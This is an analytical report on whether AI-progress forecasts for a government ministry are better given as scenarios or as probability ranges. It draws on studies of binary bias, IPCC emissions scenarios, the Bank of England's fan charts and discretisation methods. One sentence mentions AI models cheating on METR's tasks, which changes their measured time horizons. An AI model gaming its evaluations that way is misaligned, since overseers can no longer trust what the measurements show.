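Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*, found that people tend to divide continuous data into categories even when they are given none. Across experiments with 1,851 participants, people summarising a body of evidence sorted it into two bins and judged by the difference between the bins, giving too little weight to how extreme each item was. This happened with conflicting scientific reports and with common types of graph. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the research, *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, gives menu prices and factories' carbon dioxide output as examples.

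Suppose the ministry collects ten forecasts of the 2030 time horizon, and an official thinks of anything above 10,000 hours as high. In one collection, six forecasts are 12,000 hours and four are 2,000. In another, six are 100,000 and four are 8,000. Both have six high forecasts and four low ones, so an official with the binary bias would form much the same impression of each. But the average, measured in doublings, is about 5,900 hours in the first collection and 36,000 in the second.

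This experiment is probably the most relevant to officials, who often have to summarise many conflicting forecasts. Fisher and Keil also report that the bias influences how people use data to make public-policy decisions. However, the finding only partly supports the case against scenarios. If people also split the data in a graph into two bins, the ministry can't solve the problem by replacing Plateau and Take-off with a trend line. Three named cases may even preserve a distinction that a reader of the trend line would miss.

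*Seeing Stars* (Fisher et al., 2018), a companion study of customer ratings from 1 to 5, found that people separated the 4s and 5s from the 1s and 2s but didn't distinguish enough within each group. GO-Science also scores its scenarios from 1 to 5, so a reader may see adoption in Augmented Growth (4) and Transformation Economy (5) as simply "high". Customer ratings run from bad to good, though, which may make them easier to split into two groups than a neutral scale.

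### Whether scenarios make people less certain

Supporters of scenarios claim that they make planners more flexible and less sure of a single future. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) searched for experiments on the subject and found only three, all with students.

In an experiment by Paul Schoemaker (1993), MBA students forecast quantities they had chosen themselves, such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. Supporters of scenario planning hoped for this effect because people's ranges are usually too narrow. But the experiment had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they had spent longer thinking about the question.

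Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996) did include a control group. Its 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, then forecast a quantity such as world population or Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none, and reading two didn't reduce confidence. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the conflict with Schoemaker's results may come from the control group, or from his students knowing more about their subject. If familiarity explains it, the ministry's AI testers might react like Schoemaker's students and its ministers like Kuhn and Sniezek's participants.

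Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described differently. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved the students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did. Framing is also a risk with AI forecasts. A minister may well fund a testing centre after hearing "there is a one in three chance that the AI arrives before our testing centre opens" but delay it after hearing "there is a two in three chance that the centre opens in time", although both describe the same forecast. An experiment with students in one course is weak evidence that scenarios would prevent this.

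Phadnis and colleagues ran experiments in real planning workshops at American transport agencies, with invited experts from companies, government and universities. They built the scenarios with crossed axes, the method the testing ministry used. Each expert judged investments such as highways, ports and rail lines over a 30-year horizon, first with no scenario, then after a morning on one scenario, and finally after hearing about all of them.

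In the first workshop, 55% of the 343 judgements changed between the beginning and the end, but the distribution of confidence hardly changed. Experts were "highly certain" in 46% of cases both times. In the second workshop, at an ocean port, 69% of judgements changed, but average confidence was 81% both before and after.

Using a single scenario shifted experts' judgements towards investments that were useful in it. When experts changed their view of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, they became more favourable 63% of the time, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed their judgements less often, about 37% of the time. This suggests that reading only *AI 2027* would shift officials' views of which measures are worth paying for, unless they were already certain.

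The third workshop gives the best evidence for scenarios. Twenty-seven experts chose how to fund 13 types of infrastructure, with options that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money for later decisions. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. The significance test treats the 351 pairs of answers as independent, though each expert supplied 13 of them. There was also no control group, so the experts may have been responding to a questionnaire that pointed out which options were flexible. Still, they were experienced people choosing public investments under long-range uncertainty, which is close to the ministry's situation. The ministry's own scenarios led it in a similar direction, to a modest staff and a right of access.

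Scenario scholars tend to claim more for scenarios than the transport experiments support. Chermack and colleagues, including Phadnis and Schoemaker, write that a small set of scenarios can help compensate for overconfidence. The experiments support the claim about flexibility but found no general drop in confidence.

### A story beside a trend line

Official AI reports often show scenarios next to a chart of past progress. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested that combination with 68 business students in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*. Each student saw 20 weeks of past demand for six phones and tablets, then forecast demand for the following week. The researchers generated the data by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the ideal forecast was always 125.

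| What the students saw | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Chart only | 16.9 units |
| Chart with mild best-case and worst-case scenarios | 24.3 units |
| Chart with strong best-case and worst-case scenarios | 23.4 units |

By comparison, forecasting software had an average error of 10.7. The students who read scenarios seem to have picked the one that matched the latest data point and discounted the other. If demand had just risen, they would use the optimistic scenario to explain the rise and treat random variation as the start of a trend.

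Goodwin and colleagues show that scenarios make people react more to the newest number. An official could easily do this with AI. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's trend, and an official who had just read Take-off might see that one result as confirmation of the scenario. Whether this reaction makes forecasts worse depends on whether the number is noise. The experiment's data had no trend, but forecasters who gave extra weight to the latest time horizons in early 2026 would have done better than those who trusted the longer trend.

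The scenarios also didn't widen the range of outcomes the students expected. Each student estimated the chance that demand would fall within 5% of their forecast, and Goodwin and colleagues calculated the variation this implied. With or without scenarios, it was typically about 5 units. The actual variation was 12.5 units for the steadier products and 25 for the others, so the students barely adjusted for data that were twice as noisy.

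How people read a scenario also depends on which other scenarios they see. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming that a best or worst case came true. Their forecasts for one case changed when they also saw the opposite case. Seeing it should have made no difference, since each scenario describes its own possible world. If officials behave the same way, the Department of Health and Social Care may have changed how its staff read the three remaining UK scenarios by dropping the two slow ones.

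### Ranges that are too narrow

People who write ranges tend to make them too narrow. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reports that the ranges people are 90% sure of typically contain the true value about half the time. Earlier studies disagreed about whether experts do better than novices. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes an older experiment by Alpert and Raiffa in which the true value fell outside people's 50% ranges twice as often as inside.

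Widening every range is hard, as the same post explains, because a forecaster who knows about the bias may already have corrected for it, and the size of the error varies between people and questions. The ministry's forecaster gave an 80% range of 1,900 to 160,000 hours for the 2030 horizon. If that range is too narrow by as much as the ranges that McKenzie and colleagues describe, it should be about 2.4 times as wide, measured in doublings. It would then run from about 170 hours to nearly 9 million, which would hardly help with a budget.

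One remedy for overconfidence is to divide the entire range of possible values into intervals and ask people for the probability of each one, as Haran did in a doctoral dissertation. Because the intervals covered the whole range, the probabilities had to add up to 100%. This method reduced overconfidence and sometimes eliminated it. The ministry's forecaster could use it with intervals such as "under 1,000 hours" and "1,000 to 10,000 hours".

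Discrete categories improved the estimates here but worsened them in Tetlock's exercise, probably because the rules differed. Haran's intervals covered every possible value and their probabilities had to total 100%, while Tetlock's experts could keep adding probability as they thought of new branches. The intervals were also plain numbers, with no story to make one more vivid than another. This method may not work for every kind of question. In ten experiments on sports results and other people's preferences, participants who wrote out a full distribution usually became more overconfident, apparently because the exercise reinforced what they already believed.

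### Readers and the edge of a range

A well-made range can still mislead readers. The cone on American hurricane maps shows where the centre of a storm will probably go, and forecasters size it so that the centre stays inside about two times in three. Many people wrongly take its edge as the boundary between danger and safety. A house just outside is in almost as much danger as one just inside, and wind and flooding reach far beyond the storm's centre.

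The ministry's range has the same weakness. An official may treat a horizon of 170,000 hours as ruled out because the range stops at 160,000, although the forecaster put a 10% chance on everything above that. A homeowner has only hours to decide whether to leave, while an official has months and can ask the forecaster what the edge means. But the official may see only a briefing that says "between one and 80 working years", which omits the 80% probability and doesn't mention that the outcome could fall outside the range. A chart with graded shading, like the Bank of England's fan chart for inflation, at least avoids a single hard line.

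Other readers take a range for a definite outcome. When shown an interval for tomorrow's temperature, some people read the ends as the afternoon high and the overnight low, and expect both. An official could make the same mistake with an AI forecast by thinking that horizons will start 2030 at one working year and end it at 80, or that hospitals will have the low figure and software firms the high one. Stating beside the chart that there will be one value, and that nobody knows which, could prevent this.

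The ministry could test the formats itself by giving one group of officials the three scenarios, another the probability range and a third a table of intervals, then asking everyone whether to commit the 2030 budget now or hold part of it back. If the answers differed between formats as much as the transport experts' answers did before and after their workshop (65% against 50%), the ministry would need about 170 officials per format for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than 500 people, so several departments would have to run the trial together.

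## What happened when climate science and central banks chose between scenarios and ranges?

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and gave no probability for any of them. By then the Bank of England, which sets UK interest rates, had been publishing its inflation forecasts as probability ranges for several years. Critics have since pushed climate scientists to state likelihoods and the Bank to use scenarios.

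### Forty scenarios without odds

The IPCC's 2000 scenarios came from six computer models, run with a wide range of assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The IPCC grouped the results into four families, each with its own story about the 21st century. It argued that scenarios are useful for systems that are inherently unpredictable or scientifically very uncertain, and it declined to call any scenario central or most likely.

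The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, May 2001) that combating global warming starts with assessing how likely it is. According to the IPCC's later summary of this side of the argument (2007), if experts decline to give probabilities, decision makers will supply their own, without the experts' techniques for controlling known biases.

Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had both worked on the scenarios, replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Natural scientists can get probabilities from repeated measurements, they argued, but nobody can repeat the 21st century. Emissions depend on a long chain of human choices, each of which affects the next. The inputs also can't vary independently, since zero economic growth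 and very fast technological change don't usually go together.

Schneider's prediction came true later that July, when two climate scientists estimated a probability range for warming by assuming that all 35 of the scenarios they used were equally likely. This gave them a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C between 1990 and 2100. But under that assumption, the probability of each family of scenarios depends on how many the modellers happened to write for it. The family with the fastest economic growth had 17 of the original 40 scenarios, so it gets 43% if every scenario counts equally and 25% if every family does. Grubler and Nakicenovic had good reasons to distrust any particular set of odds, but people still used odds when none were provided.

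### How a high case became "business as usual"

Climate modellers later moved to four new pathways, each named after the extra heating it would cause in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, was meant as a high case, near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. It was also the only one of the four built as a future with no climate policy, which made it the obvious baseline for researchers comparing worlds with and without policy. Scientific American reported in 2020 that climate studies often called RCP8.5 a "business-as-usual" trajectory.

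Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions*, asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5, a worst-case pathway, as the most likely outcome. It requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, while existing policies pointed to roughly 3°C of warming. They wanted researchers to keep the pathway but label it as an unlikely worst case. One of their concerns was that an unreasonably bad baseline makes the Paris Agreement's goals look harder to reach than they are.

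Some climate scientists were unimpressed. Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't find the point very substantive. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, was more critical and noted that Hausfather had made a similar case a month earlier for the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues offered a more technical defence, also in 2020. They showed that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Critics applied the same method to the newer generation of scenarios and found that two middle ones fitted near-term emissions much better. Matching the first 15 years is weak evidence about 2100 because the pathways differ little at first. Similarly,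 the OECD's accelerating AI curve is only 5% ahead of the steady trend after a year.

Whether RCP8.5 was the wrong choice depends on its use. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), a Canadian research centre, asked both whether the pathway was business as usual and for whom it was useful. An engineer checking that a bridge would survive severe climate change can reasonably use a high case, but an economist estimating the expected cost of flooding also needs to include more likely futures.

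### Putting odds on emissions

Other researchers did attach probabilities to future emissions, usually starting from an identity:

emissions = population × income per person × emissions per unit of income

Adrian Raftery, a statistician at the University of Washington, and colleagues fitted statistical models to the record of each factor from 1960 to 2010 and extended them to 2100. Their 2017 projection gave a median warming of 3.2°C and a 5% chance of staying below 2°C. The 90% range for cumulative emissions included the two middle pathways and excluded both RCP8.5 and the lowest pathway.

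A year later, the economists Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts how fast the world economy would grow and ran the answers through a climate-economy model. They found a more than 35% chance that greenhouse gas concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5. The two probabilistic methods therefore disagreed about RCP8.5, which the earlier one had put outside its 90% range.

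The experts in the second study were very unsure about growth, and small differences in growth compound over 80 years. The first study carried forward a long decline in emissions per unit of income, which holds emissions down even when incomes rise. The disagreement partly supports Grubler and Nakicenovic, because a planner who saw only one study would have had a precise number and no warning of how much it depended on the method. But both studies stated their assumptions, so readers could find out why they disagreed.

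The IPCC still gives no odds for its scenarios, although in 2021 it described the likelihood of emissions as high as RCP8.5 as low, given recent developments in energy. The newest scenario set, built for the next generation of global climate models, was proposed in 2025 and finalized in 2026. Its seven scenarios range from high to very low emissions. Its designers consider the old high emissions level implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent emission trends, and their new high case is well below it. They kept a high case because researchers still need to study how bad warming could plausibly get.

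The designers attach no percentages to the seven scenarios, but they judged likelihood when they dropped the old high case. That judgement partly reflects changes since 2011, when RCP8.5 appeared. Emissions had grown fast during the previous decade, largely because of Chinese coal, so the same pathway, with the same numbers, seemed more likely then than it does now.

### What the bands of a fan chart mean

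The Bank of England chose ranges, which it shows in fan charts. Its forecasts come from the Bank's staff and the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who vote on interest rates. The Bank introduced the charts in 1992, according to Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. Aikman and Barwell, in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses from economists who follow the Bank, date their present form to February 1996.

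A fan chart shows past inflation as a line that widens into shaded bands from the forecast date. If today's circumstances arose 100 times, the committee would expect inflation in a given quarter to fall in the darkest, central band 30 times, in the next pair of bands 30 times, in the palest pair 30 times and outside the fan ten times.

To set the width of its fan, the Bank starts from the size of its past errors. Bernanke reports that the typical error (root mean squared error) of its one-year-ahead forecasts was 0.64 percentage points in 2015–19 and 4.60 from spring 2021 to autumn 2023. The table shows the fan that each figure would imply around a 2% forecast if errors followed a bell curve.

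| Part of the fan | Chance that inflation falls inside | Using errors from 2015–19 | Using errors from 2021–23 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darkest band | 30% | 1.8% to 2.2% | 0.2% to 3.8% |
| Darkest band and the next pair | 60% | 1.5% to 2.5% | −1.9% to 5.9% |
| Whole fan | 90% | 0.9% to 3.1% | −5.6% to 9.6% |

UK inflation rose above 10% in 2022, outside even the widest range. The Bank's actual charts use forecast errors going back to 2004 and give less weight to those from 2020. The committee then widens or narrows the fan if it thinks uncertainty is unusually high or low, and skews it if it sees more risk on one side.

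With a skewed fan, the average forecast differs from the most likely one, as in the AI forecasts whose average fell years after the most likely date. Richard Barwell, a former Bank economist, argues in the same collection that interest rates should depend on the average, because it takes every outcome into account. Scenarios can illustrate the risks around the most likely path, but the committee can't work out the average from them.

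David Aikman adds that outsiders can check the bands against later inflation, but he sees no obvious way to do the same for scenarios. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (2025), Aikman, Bidder and colleagues found that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so. A statistical model of the extremes did better in some respects.

### Why Bernanke wanted to drop the chart

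The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting after it had largely failed to anticipate the inflation of 2021–23. Bernanke found little reason to single out the Bank, since the European Central Bank and Sweden's central bank had made larger errors over the same period, though Canada's, Norway's and New Zealand's had made smaller ones. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), a formal evaluation, found that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite the recent errors.

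Bernanke nevertheless recommended eliminating the fan charts, mainly because of how the Bank made them. The committee's adjustments to width and skew seemed to have little or no basis in data, so the charts gave a false sense of precision. The committee also adjusted each chart separately, even though a higher risk of inflation ought to change the chart for unemployment as well. Making the charts consistent with each other would take hundreds of simulations, which Bernanke thought impractical.

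The other reason was that few people used them. Most of the journalists and market participants Bernanke's team interviewed thought the charts communicated little, and the media rarely showed them. Kate Barker, who sat on the committee from 2001 to 2010, writes that market commentators understood the central path and the skew well but probably learned little from changes in the fan's width. She recalls that the committee decided to widen the fan during the financial crisis, and that it never seemed appropriate to announce less uncertainty. The same reluctance would bias any range officials adjust by hand.

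Bernanke wanted to replace the charts with a published record of past errors, a written description of the risks and a regular set of alternative scenarios beside the central forecast. A scenario could show what the Bank would do if energy prices jumped, or how its policy would perform if one of its main assumptions about the economy were wrong. These scenarios come with a central forecast and a quantitative model, unlike GO-Science's stories about AI. Aikman thinks much of what Bernanke describes is really sensitivity analysis, in which an economist changes one assumption and reruns the model.

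Bernanke also worried that readers ignore the conditions attached to a forecast. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, although it was generally expected to help. Readers similarly overlooked RCP8.5's assumption of no climate policy.

Several economists doubted that scenarios would be more rigorous. Charles Goodhart, another former member of the committee, said that there are a huge number of potential scenarios and that choosing among them is surely "even more ad hoc than the fan chart". Barker expected awkward questions whenever the Bank dropped a scenario it had used before.

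### Three scenarios and no central forecast

The Bank committed to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, but it hasn't followed the one on fan charts exactly. Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025), in *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, wrote that the Bank would keep the charts "for now" and base them only on past forecast errors. The committee would describe its view of the risks in words instead of adjusting the fan by hand. This answers Bernanke's complaint about unsupported judgement, but it means the fan can't widen when the committee knows something unusual is happening.

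The Bank has also begun to publish evaluations of its own forecasts, starting with the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). In February 2026 the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set scenarios beside a central projection that most of the committee considered a reasonable baseline. Then war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England's April report had no central projection, only three scenarios:

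| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on effects on wages and other prices | Inflation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Follow the prices in futures markets | None | Peaks a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 |
| B | Peak at similar levels but stay higher for longer | Modest | Peaks a little over 3.5% at the end of 2026 |
| C | Rise sharply and stay high | Much stronger | Peaks above 6% at the start of 2027 |

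Reuters (2026) attributed the change to uncertainty caused by the war. The fullest assessment so far is *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech given that June by committee member Alan Taylor. Taylor points out that the three scenarios vary both energy prices and knock-on effects. Each has three levels, but of the nine possible combinations the Bank published only the diagonal, from low-low to high-high. Readers couldn't tell how much of the difference between B and C came from energy and how much from wages. Taylor concedes that the diagonal may be unavoidable, because a large enough energy shock could itself set off the wage increases. The testing ministry has the same problem with AI capability and adoption, which probably rise together.

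Taylor also reconstructed the forecast that the Bank would normally have published, and it fell between A and B. Both scenarios were fairly central, but the Bank's staff had set Scenario C at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices implied by options markets. The three were therefore far from equally likely, and being in the middle did not make B the most likely. Taylor warns that people tend to assume the middle scenario is the central one, as Shell's managers did in the 1970s, and suggests publishing probabilities alongside the scenarios. Taylor doesn't expect scenarios to replace the central forecast, because every scenario departs from some baseline, and adds that the Bank's forecasts would still be uncertain without the fan chart.

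The April scenarios did let market participants in a Bank survey say where they expected interest rates to go in each case, and Taylor found their answers consistent with how the committee would respond. A fan chart for inflation alone can't show that, because it combines futures that call for different interest rates. But the scenarios' numbers attracted criticism. According to Traders Union's *Bank of England oil shock forecasts face credibility questions*, which relays a Financial Times article, they differ materially from what the Bank's own August 2025 estimates imply about oil prices.

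By July the Bank of England had a central projection again, and judged that the risks to inflation were tilted upwards. In November it expected inflation to reach around 5% by the middle of 2027. None of its April scenarios has that path. Inflation would already be falling by then in A and B, and it peaks earlier and higher in C. Treated as the only possible paths, the April scenarios would have failed within seven months. They worked better as a range, since the new projection peaks between B and C, but readers in April couldn't have known how likely an outcome between those two was. In June Taylor thought a benign outcome had become more likely, so a probability published then might have been too optimistic.

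### What carries over to AI

The Bank can draw a fan chart because it has forecast the same quantity every quarter for decades, and official statisticians then publish the actual figures. By Bernanke's review, it had about 80 quarterly forecasts since 2004 to learn from. METR introduced its time horizon only in March 2025, so four-year forecasts of it have no track record yet. Even the Bank's long record didn't help much in 2021, when its typical error rose to seven times its size in the calm years.

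Measures of AI progress are also less settled than those of emissions or inflation. Climate scientists estimate carbon dioxide emissions mainly from records of the fuel people burn, and inflation has an official definition. METR's estimate of a single AI model's time horizon can differ more than twentyfold depending on how METR counts cheating. If the 2030 result is equally ambiguous, two honest forecasters could disagree about whether it fell within the forecast range.

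The Bank also keeps inflation near its target of about 2% by raising or lowering interest rates. No institution does this for AI capability, so an AI range should keep widening with time. It also widens much faster than a range for emissions. If one forecaster expects emissions to grow 1% a year and another 3%, their figures for four years later differ by 8%. Over the same period, the ratio between the high and low ends of the ministry's forecast grows more than 80-fold.

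Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection applies much more strongly to whether a parliament will give testers access to unreleased AI models than to the total compute that AI developers use. Researchers have tracked compute for years, but the parliament's decision is a single political choice with no series of past cases to extrapolate from. A ministry could therefore put a range on compute and write separate scenarios for the parliament's decision.

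The speed of AI also leaves less time to correct a mistake. The criticism in Nature came nine years after RCP8.5 was published, and emissions changed slowly in the meantime. The OECD's lowest AI scenario was out of date for software in the month it was released. The Bank, which revises its forecast every quarter, needed only one report to return to a central projection. GO-Science took about two and a half years to update its first AI scenarios, during which the longest time horizon grew more than a hundredfold.

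## When does reducing a range to a few cases change a decision?

Planners often can't calculate with a full probability range, so they replace it with a few representative values. Decision analysts call this discretisation, and they know fairly precisely how much accuracy it loses. The loss is almost zero for some decisions, but for others, three sensible cases lead to the opposite choice from the full range.

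### Three cases in place of a range

Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, compared the common ways of simplifying a range. The rule they recommend uses the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles:

average of *f* ≈ 0.185 × *f*(*x*₅) + 0.63 × *f*(*x*₅₀) + 0.185 × *f*(*x*₉₅)

Here *x* is the uncertain quantity, and *f* is the outcome the planner cares about, such as a cost that depends on *x*. The weights come from a 1965 formula by Pearson and Tukey for estimating averages. Keefer and Bodily treated the weights as probabilities, as if *x* could take only those three values.

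In tests on 78 distributions, some symmetrical and others lopsided, the rule's largest error was 0.07% for the average and 1.6% for the variance, a measure of spread. A formula that project managers commonly used, based on the most likely value and the two extremes, typically had an error of 42% for the average.

A normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 shows why three points can work so well. Its 5th and 95th percentiles, −1.645 and 1.645, have equal weights, so they cancel and give an average of exactly 0. The average of the squares is 2 × 0.185 × 1.645², or 1.001, against a true value of 1. The rule therefore accounts almost exactly for the level, slope and curvature of *f*, which describe most of the behavior of a consequence that changes smoothly.

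Suppose the ministry's forecaster extends the trend from GPT-5's 26 minutes in August 2025 to December 2030, 64 months later, and is unsure only of the doubling time. The forecaster gives the doubling time a lognormal distribution (its logarithm follows a bell curve) with a median of seven months, METR's original estimate, and a standard deviation of 0.38 in the natural logarithm. The 5th percentile is then 3.7 months and the 95th is 13.1.

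Suppose also that the ministry's testing centre has to write a harder set of tasks each time the horizon doubles, at £1 million a time. The horizon doubles 17.1 times in the fast case, 9.1 times in the middle one and 4.9 times in the slow one. With the rule's weights, the expected cost is £9.83 million. Using the full distribution changes that figure by no more than £2,000, so three cases are enough for this budget.

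Three cases can give a poor estimate of average costs even when costs change smoothly with the horizon. If the centre paid people to attempt tasks as long as the horizon, its costs would rise with the horizon. The three cases give an average horizon of about 11,300 hours, while the exact average is infinite, because very short doubling times are extremely unlikely but produce enormous horizons. Real horizons can't grow without limit, so the forecaster would have to set a maximum, and the average would then depend heavily on that maximum. Keefer and Bodily warn against using three points for very lopsided distributions. On the most lopsided one in their tables, the rule underestimates the variance by 77%.

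The rule also extends to several uncertain factors. Three cases for each of two factors make nine combinations, and Keefer and Bodily found that these reproduced the average and variance of the two factors' product with typical errors under 0.6%. But six factors need 729 combinations.

### A centre that can test up to one month

Now suppose the centre can test AI systems only on tasks of up to one working month, or 167 hours. If the horizon in December 2030 is longer, the centre can't find the limits of the strongest models. It makes little difference whether the horizon exceeds 167 hours by an hour or by a year.

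| Case | Weight | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 18.5% | 13.1 months | 13 hours |
| Middle | 63% | 7 months | 245 hours |
| Fast | 18.5% | 3.7 months | 60,000 hours |

The horizon exceeds 167 hours in two of the three cases, which together carry 81.5% of the weight. To grow from 26 minutes to 167 hours, the horizon has to double 8.6 times, which happens within 64 months if the doubling time is below about 7.5 months. Under the full distribution, the chance of that is 57%.

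For a centre with twice the capacity, 334 hours, the three cases instead understate the chance that AI outgrows the centre. They give 18.5%, because only the fast case exceeds 334 hours, while the full distribution gives 45%.

Both errors come from the middle case, whose 63% weight represents every horizon from about 39 to 3,200 hours. The rule treats all of these horizons as 245 hours, so a capacity slightly below 245 hours fails in the whole middle group, and one slightly above it succeeds in the whole group. The true chance of failure is close to 50% on either side. Keefer and Bodily calculate that the three-point rule can misstate the chance of crossing a line by as much as 31.5 percentage points, with the largest error right beside the median. Averaging hides the problem because the overestimate on one side of the median offsets the underestimate on the other.

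Suppose the ministry is deciding whether to double the centre's capacity from one month to two, at a cost of £4 million, and that being unable to test the strongest models would do £10 million of harm. The extra capacity helps only if the horizon ends up between 167 and 334 hours. Under the three cases, the chance of that is 63%, so the upgrade is worth £6.3 million and the ministry buys it. Under the full distribution, the chance is about 12% and the upgrade is worth £1.2 million. Relying on the three cases would therefore lose the ministry nearly £3 million on average.

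If the upgrade cost £8 million or £1 million, both methods would lead to the same choice. So reducing the range to a few cases changes the decision only if there is a threshold, the threshold is near one of the cases, and the price falls between the two estimates of what the upgrade is worth.

Whether the second condition holds can depend on the forecast. If the median is METR's current fit of a little over four months and the spread is unchanged, the full distribution implies a 93% chance of outgrowing a one-month centre and an 88% chance of outgrowing a two-month centre. With the three cases, both chances are 81.5%. The upgrade isn't worth buying under either method, because AI would probably outgrow the larger centre too.

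### More cases or better-placed ones

Using more cases reduces the error, and so does giving the middle case less weight. *Reexamining Discrete Approximations* reports that oil and gas companies often use the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, weighted either 30%, 40% and 30% or 25%, 50% and 25%, and that a company tends to be committed to one of the two weightings. Keefer and Bodily also tested five percentiles with equal weights.

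| What the forecaster uses | Chance that AI outgrows a one-month centre | Chance that AI outgrows a two-month centre | Largest possible error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full distribution | 57% | 45% | None |
| 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles, 20% each | 60% | 40% | 10 points |
| 10th, 50th and 90th, at 30%, 40% and 30% | 70% | 30% | 20 points |
| 5th, 50th and 95th, at 18.5%, 63% and 18.5% | 81.5% | 18.5% | 31.5 points |

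The methods rank in the opposite order when the planner wants the variance. In Keefer and Bodily's tests, the variance was off by 21.5% on average with the five equal cases and by less than 0.5% with the rule at the bottom of the table. The best set of cases therefore depends on what the planner will use them for.

When a decision switches at some critical level, Keefer and Bodily recommend drawing the whole curve first and then choosing cases to fit the critical part. For the centre's upgrade, this means cutting the range at 167 and 334 hours. The horizon has a 43% chance of falling below 167 hours, a 12% chance of falling between the two cuts and a 45% chance of exceeding 334 hours. These three cases are as discrete as Plateau, Steady Climb and Take-off, but they give the exact answer to the upgrade question.

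Cases chosen to fit one decision-maker's threshold would serve others with different thresholds poorly. A health regulator might care whether AI can work through a one-hour consultation, while a defence ministry might care whether it can complete tasks that take several years. GO-Science writes one set of five scenarios for the whole UK government, so its boundaries can't match every department's thresholds. A department that knows its own threshold would do better to return to the underlying scale and divide it there.

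### Odds on the scenarios, with ranges inside them

Planners can also keep the named scenarios and attach numbers to them. A conditional forecast is a prediction of what will happen if something else is true, such as how fast the economy will grow if AI progress is rapid. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), people gave a probability for each of three AI scenarios and then forecast the US economy in each.

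The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. Participants took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts received $100 an hour.

All three scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots unload dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate one, AI handles almost all software jobs of up to five days, and robot taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, no freelance engineer can outperform AI, and AI agents can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive.

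Reality could easily fall between these descriptions, so it is hard to assign probabilities to the OECD and UK scenarios. Karger and colleagues avoided this problem by asking forecasters to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 choosing which of three scenarios best matches the world. The panel would match an in-between outcome to the closest scenario, a judgment usually left to readers. The forecasters then gave the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. Barring a tie, exactly one will be, so the probabilities can add up to 100%.

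The economists gave slow progress a 38.6% chance, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. The table shows the median forecasts of annual US growth from 2025 to 2029. The probability that the AI experts gave to moderate or rapid progress comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's short summary of the study.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, overall forecast | Growth if slow | Growth if moderate | Growth if rapid |
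| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |

Karger and colleagues also asked for a low and a high figure, but only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. The economists' 10th-to-90th-percentile range for growth was 1.0% to 4.0% overall and 1.2% to 5.5% in the rapid scenario.

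### Putting the pieces back together

The law of total probability combines forecasts like these into one. The chance of an outcome is its chance in each scenario, multiplied by the chance of that scenario and added up:

P(outcome) = P(outcome | slow) × P(slow) + P(outcome | moderate) × P(moderate) + P(outcome | rapid) × P(rapid)

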